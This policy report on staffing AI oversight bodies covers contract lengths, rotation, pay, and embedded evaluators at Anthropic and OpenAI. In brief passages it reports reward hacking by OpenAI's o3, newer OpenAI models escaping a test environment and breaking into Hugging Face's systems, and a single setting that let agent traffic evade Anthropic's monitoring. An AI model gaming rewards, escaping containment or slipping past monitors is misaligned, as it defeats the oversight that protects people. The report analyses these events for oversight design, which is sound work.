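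The AI Security Institute's technical leadership has thinned out more. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led a governance team at OpenAI. From August 2025 she divided her time between the institute and 10 Downing Street (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser*, 2025). She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). As vice-chair she will still advise the institute, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June 2026, but by November the institute listed him as a former chief scientist.

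In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent, the science department, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Moving a whole organisation keeps its teams together, so it should do less harm than moving people one by one. But the director answers to someone new, and officials in the new department have to learn what the institute does.

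In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that summer, Byrne (2026), who chairs the parliamentary committee, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting, then offered a date when members of parliament were away. Byrne did not say why. The delay coincided with the change of director and department, but an overworked office could be just as slow without such a change.

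Nobody publishes how many of the institute's staff came from AI companies or how many have left to join them. Recruits from these companies know how developers build models, but their bias towards their old employers, described earlier, may outlast a two-year contract. The short contracts also give them no lasting stake in the institute's work, and so less reason to stay.

### The European Union

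The European AI Office has more formal power than the American or British bodies. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has been able to fine companies under those rules since August 2026. The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, and said in 2025 that it had more than 125. The staff include lawyers, economists, policy officials and technology specialists.

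These people work under several kinds of contract. The EU's staff regulations and the Commission's rules on secondment limit how long most of them can stay.

| Kind of staff | Longest stay |
|---|---|
| Officials, who normally enter through a competition | No limit |
| Temporary agents filling a permanent post | Four years, renewable once for up to two more |
| Contract agents doing specialist or support work for the Commission | Six years in total |
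| National experts, on secondment from member states | Four years, or six in exceptional cases |

The Commission also limits most combinations of these temporary contracts to seven years in any twelve-year period, so a technology specialist cannot avoid the six-year limit by repeatedly switching between contract types.

Six years is generous compared with Britain's 12 to 24 months. A contract agent who needs two years to learn the job and stays for six averages 83 per cent of full competence. But the Commission hired many of the office's specialists at about the same time. Those who started in autumn 2024 must leave by autumn 2030 unless they win permanent posts. The people who worked on the office's first AI Act cases could therefore leave within a few months of each other, just as it has built up several years of cases.

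Specialists usually get a permanent post through an open competition, which tests general skills as well as technical knowledge and can take a long time. The best specialists can most easily find other work while they wait. The Commission could lose fewer of them by running competitions for AI specialists well before 2030, or by spreading out its recruitment from now on.

The Commission encourages its permanent officials to change jobs regularly, and usually moves those in posts it classes as sensitive after about five years, to reduce the risk of collusion. If the Commission applies that rule to officials who deal directly with AI companies, it will be the closest any European AI regulator comes to scheduled rotation. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's first head, had previously run the Commission's AI policy directorate, so she already had long experience in the field when she started.

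The Commission publishes staff numbers for whole departments, but it does not seem to publish departures, vacancies or average tenure for the AI Office. The proportions of officials, temporary agents and contract agents are also hard to establish from outside. These proportions matter because an office made up mostly of contract agents would face a much larger loss in 2030 than one made up mostly of officials.

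### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan relies more on borrowed staff than the other two countries do. Its AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. A council of ministries and agencies guides the institute's work. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, took the post while also working as an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan. The institute's staff have included employees of the host agency, ministry officials and people seconded from companies.

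Officials on such secondments in Japan usually return to their ministries after about two years, though the institute does not appear to publish how long its own secondees stay. If they stay about as long, the host agency's permanent employees have to preserve institutional memory, as the permanent reviewers do at Japan's medicines agency.

Secondees from companies raise a conflict of interest that Japan has faced before in telecoms and nuclear power. It matters less at the institute for now, because the institute writes guidance and methods for testing AI and does not license or punish anyone. But a secondee can still shape a test that her employer's products will later have to pass. The government's AI plan of December 2025 called for a much stronger institute, and the risk will grow if the institute expands, because the quickest way to do so is to borrow people from industry.

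South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. It was led by Kim Myung-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University, and planned for around 30 staff. The laboratory's researchers are not civil servants, so they are not subject to the ministries' circular posting, which rotates officials between jobs, and can spend a career on one subject.

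The science ministry oversees the laboratory, and the AI officials there who read the researchers' work can expect to move every few years unless they join the specialist track described earlier. A researcher may have to explain the same test to a new official every two years. This is better than rotating the researchers, because the knowledge that takes longest to acquire stays in place, but advice from a stable institute is only useful if someone in the ministry understands it.

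Singapore's government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million and designated it the country's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Academics lead the institute and draw on researchers from other institutions, while the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, handles policy and works with companies. The institute does not seem to rely much on staff on loan from ministries or companies. University researchers often work on fixed-term contracts tied to a grant, so many of them may leave when the grant ends, even though they are not rotated between posts.

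Neither the Korean nor the Singaporean institute appears to publish figures on departures or length of service. Such figures would not mean much yet for these institutes or Japan's, because all three are too new. Someone who joined Japan's institute on its opening day had served less than three years by the end of 2026.

### Why people leave

Departures for different reasons can look the same in the statistics. A researcher who takes a better offer, a contract agent who reaches her six-year limit, and Burns would each count as one person leaving the government.

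Political removal is the best-documented cause of departures in the United States and has no clear counterpart in the other five bodies. Burns is the clearest example. Kelly resigned so soon after the change of president that she might well have lost the post anyway, but a job at an AI company may have been part of the attraction. Fall's case is unclear because the Commerce Department gave no reason for his resignation, saying only that the appointment was temporary. Three short tenures at one small centre are too few to estimate a rate, but Burns's removal may also discourage researchers from choosing CAISSI over a company. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials invest in learning only if they expect to keep their jobs and have a say.

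Most observers expect market exit at bodies like these, with staff leaving for better pay or prospects, but there is little public evidence of it. The strategist who left the British institute went to a charity, not to a company that outbid the government. Britain's senior digital and data officials already resign more often than their colleagues, so a high resignation rate among AI researchers would not be surprising. To confirm it, the institute would have to publish how many technical staff resign each year and where they go.

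The American and British bodies almost never use scheduled rotation for technical jobs, and neither appears to move its evaluators to unrelated work after a set period. Beaumont's return to GCHQ resembles the end of a secondment, and Ilott's promotion was a normal career move for a successful British official. Japan's use of staff borrowed from ministries comes closest to rotation.

Fixed-term contracts and rotation both set a date for an official's departure, but a rotated official's successor can still consult her. When a fixed-term contract ends, the official leaves her employer altogether and may go to work for a company the agency tests. Fixed-term contracts therefore have the disadvantages of scheduled rotation without its main advantage, unless the agency renews the contract or keeps in touch with her.

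If the agencies published monthly departure figures, the timing could help to separate these causes. Political departures should cluster in the months after a change of government or minister, as transfers do among India's district officers. Market exits should rise and fall with hiring at AI companies. Departures due to expiring contracts should follow recruitment by the length of the contract, so most of the 12- to 24-month contracts that Britain advertised in 2024 would have run out by the middle of 2026. The institute's personnel records would show how many of those recruits are still there.

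## Staffing choices for AI oversight bodies

An AI oversight body can decide how long its contracts last, whether staff rotate between subjects or between the companies they oversee, what they earn, where they may work next and which records they leave behind. Britain's institute, for example, offered its early recruits contracts of 12 to 24 months. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from banking, medicines and nuclear power, and AI differs from all three in ways that affect which choices are best.

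### How AI differs from banking and medicines

A statistician can still use what they learned twenty years ago about handling dropouts in drug trials, but methods for testing AI can become outdated within months because companies keep changing their models and the tools and permissions they give them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outside evaluators ask a company's researchers whether its techniques for keeping models aligned with their developers' intentions will still work in three, six and twelve months.

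Knowledge of how models go wrong seems to last longer. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, became more inclined during training to pursue whatever its scoring system rewarded. In July 2026 newer OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues point out that the same drive to find out how the scoring worked was a main motive. An evaluator who had worked on o3 would have had reason to watch for that drive.

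AI companies pay far more than most regulated industries. The British institute's top technical salary is £145,000, and leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that. If a company offers three times as much, matching it would cost the institute an extra £290,000 a year per person. That comes to £29 million for 100 technical staff, or 44 per cent of the institute's budget, and £1.45 million for five, or about 2 per cent.

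Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator who changes jobs is most likely to join a company whose models she has tested. The pool of outside evaluators is also small. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is also a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If a few of its best people left for a company, oversight would weaken in several places at once. Competition for these people will grow because an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

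### Moving staff between companies

A public body can move its evaluators from one AI company to another while keeping them in model testing, much as American bank regulators move examiners between large banks. The supervisors who went to the ninth district in 1986 did useful work on thrifts they had never seen, and much of the skill of AI testing also carries over between companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered the same detailed questionnaire and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An evaluator who has read four companies' answers can tell when one company's explanation differs from the others.

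An oversight body loses some knowledge of how a particular company works each time it rotates staff. In March 2026 one METR evaluator spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel the agents' traffic, so that much of it was likely to escape monitoring. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Still, one person found it in three weeks, which suggests that an experienced newcomer can learn a single system fairly quickly, although a company has many such systems and they change.

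Trade secrets are a harder problem than lost knowledge. A bank examiner reassigned to another bank takes little that the second bank could copy, but an AI evaluator may know how a rival trains its models. In a note on confidentiality, METR (2026) describes giving unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda" and making a separate copy of its code for each evaluation, which only the people working on it can open. These precautions don't help when an evaluator is reassigned to a rival company, because she takes what she knows with her. But if testing methods become outdated within months, many secrets probably do too, and a year away from company work between assignments might remove most of the risk.

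### Specialist tracks and pay

South Korea's seven-year specialist posts cover AI, which makes them the clearest attempt to give AI staff career prospects that make a difficult subject worth learning. The same reforms would abolish salary caps by position and raise the share of director and division-head posts open to outsiders from 7 per cent to at least 12 per cent by 2030, according to the Asia Business Daily. Abolishing the caps may matter more for AI than the seven-year rule, because a company can offer a specialist enough money to leave in her second year.

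An evaluator paid £435,000 would earn well over twice the prime minister's salary, which few ministers would want to defend. Limiting such pay to a few posts would keep the total cost small, but the rest of the team would do similar work for a third of the pay.

The objection to specialist careers most relevant to AI is that a specialist may be expert in tests that are no longer useful. If pay rose with years in the field, hers would rise anyway. The oversight body would have to check her skill against current models, perhaps once a year, for example by planting faults in a test system and seeing which ones she finds. It would also have to give her time to keep up, which would leave her less time for testing.

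### Staggered contracts and paid overlap

A new oversight body can avoid a mass departure, like the one the European AI Office may face in 2030, by giving its first recruits contracts of different lengths. This has almost no drawbacks apart from some resentment among people who get shorter contracts for the same work.

A three-month paid overlap between a departing employee and her successor adds about 8 per cent to staff time on a three-year posting and 17 per cent on an 18-month contract. The overlap would probably make up for the added time if it saved the newcomer three months of finding things out alone, and it plausibly would in a job where much of the knowledge is unwritten. Nobody has measured this for AI testing.

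Handovers and planned overlaps are possible only when the employer knows about a departure in advance. A tester who resigns to join a company the body oversees should lose access to confidential material at once, which rules out a handover. Recruitment can also be slow, particularly when security clearance depends on years of residence, and a successor who arrives late can turn a planned overlap into a gap. Pairing people throughout their contracts gives better protection because each has a colleague who already knows the work, but it leaves fewer people free to start new tests.

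### Secondments, shares and later jobs

Japan's telecoms ministry let employees of the dominant operators see rivals' confidential bids. An AI oversight body could avoid that by refusing staff on loan from any company it tests and hiring those companies' employees only if they resign first. This would shrink the pool of recruits, since some engineers would come for a year but not give up their jobs.

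A former employee who still owns shares in a company keeps a financial interest in it after she resigns. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. If a government tester held £1 million of a company's shares and her report cut their value by 5 per cent, she would lose £50,000, about a third of a year's pay at the top of the British scale. A public body can require recruits to sell their shares, though shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly.

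Rules on the jobs evaluators take afterwards are more contentious. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins the company she assessed or one of its competitors. This would protect the company's secrets from competitors and reduce the evaluator's temptation to be lenient towards a possible employer. They note that an AI company's own employees may be free to move directly to a rival, so an evaluator under such a rule could pose less risk to the company's secrets than they do.

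The few companies that a post-employment ban would cover are most of the market for a researcher's skills. If she earned £145,000 at the oversight body and had an offer of £435,000, a one-year ban without pay would cost her three years of government salary. If the body kept paying her during the ban, she would still give up £290,000, and some of her knowledge would be out of date by the end of the year. A ban of three to six months on full pay would be easier to accept, together with a rule that takes her off a company's work as soon as she starts talking to it about a job. That rule relies on her to report those talks. A second tester who checks her conclusions would be some protection if she did not.

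### Protected terms for directors

A law could help an AI body avoid the rapid turnover of directors seen at the American centre by giving its director a term of five or six years, as American and French nuclear commissioners had, and allowing removal only for stated causes such as misconduct. The director could then stay through a change of government and finish the work she started, including work that makes companies or ministers uncomfortable.

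A protected term would also shield a director who was incompetent or too close to the industry, so checks on candidates before appointment would matter more. The legal protection may also be weak. In 2025 the US Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of independent agencies while their lawsuits continued, despite statutes limiting the grounds for removal. Even a secure director depends on ministers for money and staff, and a government that dislikes her findings can move her senior people to another office. She may also choose to leave before her term ends, as Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic illustrates. Congress or a parliament could make interference more visible by requiring the government to explain any removal or large budget cut in writing.

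### Tests, results and reasons

The easiest way to preserve knowledge is to keep old tests, their results and the reasons for decisions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated public list of METR's assessments, which goes back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and marks those the company was involved in. Newcomers can use it to see which models METR has examined and when. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

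Repeating a test requires access to the model, which the company usually controls. When the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they could not question the model involved. A public body should therefore keep full transcripts of what a model did, not just its scores. It could also ask companies to keep older models available for a few years.

Old tests lose value, and some become misleading. If a test leaks into the data that companies train on, models will score better on it without having become more capable. Staff who inherit a large archive may also keep running tests out of habit. A short note on why the team stopped using each test would help with both problems, since successors could learn what the test missed and whether a new version might work. Writing these notes takes time from testing, and a team under pressure to assess the next release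 will tend to put them off.

### A twelve-person team

To see how the choices fit together, take a public body whose twelve-person team tests the models of four companies, A to D. It has:

- a director on a protected six-year term;
- five specialists on permanent contracts, with pay tied to skill, four of whom each lead the work on one company while the fifth looks after shared tests and records;
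- six testers on fixed-term contracts, who work on all four companies' models.

Each year the specialist in charge of shared tests becomes the lead for one company, and that company's previous lead takes over the shared tests. Once the cycle is running, a lead spends four years with a company and one year on shared tests before she moves to another company. During that year she can write up what she learned, catch up on new methods and answer her successor's questions, while the first company's confidential information becomes less current.

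Of the first six testers, two get two-year contracts, two get three-year contracts and two get four-year contracts. All later contracts last three years. The last column of the table shows what would happen if all twelve people instead signed three-year contracts on the same day.

| End of year | Who leaves | Company that gets a new lead | Original members still on the team | Who leaves if all contracts start together |
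|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A | 12 | Nobody |
| 2 | Testers 1 and 2 | B | 10 | Nobody |
| 3 | Testers 3 and 4 | C | 8 | All twelve |
| 4 | Testers 5 and 6 | D | 6 | Nobody |
| 5 | The successors of testers 1 and 2 | A | 6 | Nobody |
| 6 | The successors of testers 3 and 4, and the director | B | 5 | All twelve |

If two testers a year each overlap with a successor for three months, the overlap takes half a person-year, or about 4 per cent of the team's time. Changes of company lead need no extra staff, because the previous lead is still in the office.

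The table leaves out resignations, which could easily outnumber planned departures. If each specialist has a one in five chance of resigning each year, an average of 1.3 of the original five will remain after six years, and there is a 22 per cent chance that none will. If better pay cut the yearly chance to one in ten, an average of 2.7 would remain, and the chance of losing all five would be about 2 per cent. Matching outside offers for five people may therefore be worth £1.45 million a year, though nobody knows how much resignations would fall if pay rose.

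The plan is vulnerable because each company has only one lead. If a lead resigns, the specialist on shared tests can step in, but then nobody looks after the tests. A body of twenty could give each company a deputy, but with twelve people, the testers who work on all four companies' models have to fill in.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

A version of this staffing problem already exists in the private sector. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its offices and internal tools, along with company equipment, and compared them to resident bank examiners. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*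 (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Transluce's assessors resemble bank examiners in their daily work, since both sit in the company's offices and follow it over time. But a bank examiner's agency has legal powers over the bank and chooses whom to send, while Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it places there, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Charnock and colleagues give one official precedent for such approval in nuclear inspection, where states must consent to individual international inspectors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

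Rotation hardly matters on a visit of six weeks or four months, which is too short for evaluators to lose their fresh perspective, but it does matter at Anthropic, where METR's presence is meant to continue. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, partly because evaluators who stay can follow a fix to completion. They acknowledge that working closely with a company for a long time may threaten evaluators' independence, and suggest rotating them between successive reviews. Where there are too few people for that, they suggest that colleagues who do not work inside the company review the findings periodically.

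Because of secrecy, staff rotation loses more knowledge in AI oversight than in banking. A bank examiner's successor can read the agency's confidential files. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted material, but readers cannot reconstruct the reasoning. Conversations are even harder to preserve. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under terms like these, much of what evaluators know will remain in their heads or in notes that may have to stay on company premises.

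Replacing one METR evaluator with another would do little about ties that the whole organisation shares. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. If those ties affect METR's judgement, they would probably affect a new evaluator's too. State bank examiners' leniency similarly seems to have come more from their agencies' circumstances than from individual friendships. A second organisation with different staff and funding would be a better check. OpenAI's use of four assessors is a step in that direction, but each covers a different subject, so for now they mostly do not check one another.

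On balance, METR should rotate its people at Anthropic, but slowly. If it replaced two of the six each year, everyone would stay for three years and four would always have at least a year's experience. Before anyone left, METR would need Anthropic to agree that successors could read that person's unredacted notes. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds evaluators' notes, as a way to protect secrets. It would also preserve the notes for the next team.

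Anthropic and METR could measure how much rotation reduces evaluators' ability to find faults. Anthropic could plant faults in a copy of its monitoring system, then have evaluators with a year's experience at the company and new arrivals search for them separately. If the newcomers found nearly as many, METR could rotate people more often. If they found faults that the experienced group had missed, that would be the first direct evidence in this field for the value of bringing in new evaluators. Six people are too few for one trial to settle the question, so Anthropic and METR would have to repeat it as the team changed.

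### Where the proposals disagree

Published proposals differ on how long staff should stay in place. South Korea wants its AI specialists to stay in one field for at least seven years, while Charnock and colleagues suggest moving evaluators between reviews. A regulator could do both by keeping specialists in one field but changing which companies they deal with. The South Korean announcements focus on exempting specialists from rotation and do not appear to cover this.

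The disagreement over past ties is sharper. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if the independence rules for accountants applied to it, and that it also lacks the staff and authority to check the company. Charnock and colleagues consider excluding everyone with links to AI developers impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the necessary skills. They prefer disclosure and case-by-case management. Gyges's standard is reasonable for whoever signs the final judgement on a company. Applying it to the whole team would probably leave an oversight body unable to understand the evidence, a weakness that seriously harmed Japan's old nuclear regulator.

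South Korea plans to ease its limits on what officials recruited from the private sector may do after they leave, to attract more of them. Charnock and colleagues instead list cooling-off periods among the safeguards to consider, though they accept that these make recruitment harder. The right choice depends on how much a short cooling-off period deters good applicants, which an AI body could find out by asking the people who turn down its offers.

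Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes whether evaluators have enough access and resources and whether their findings affect a company's decisions. Apollo warns that without these, embedded evaluation "may not amount to much". The warning also applies to public bodies, because companies may feel free to ignore a team even if the government staggers its contracts well.
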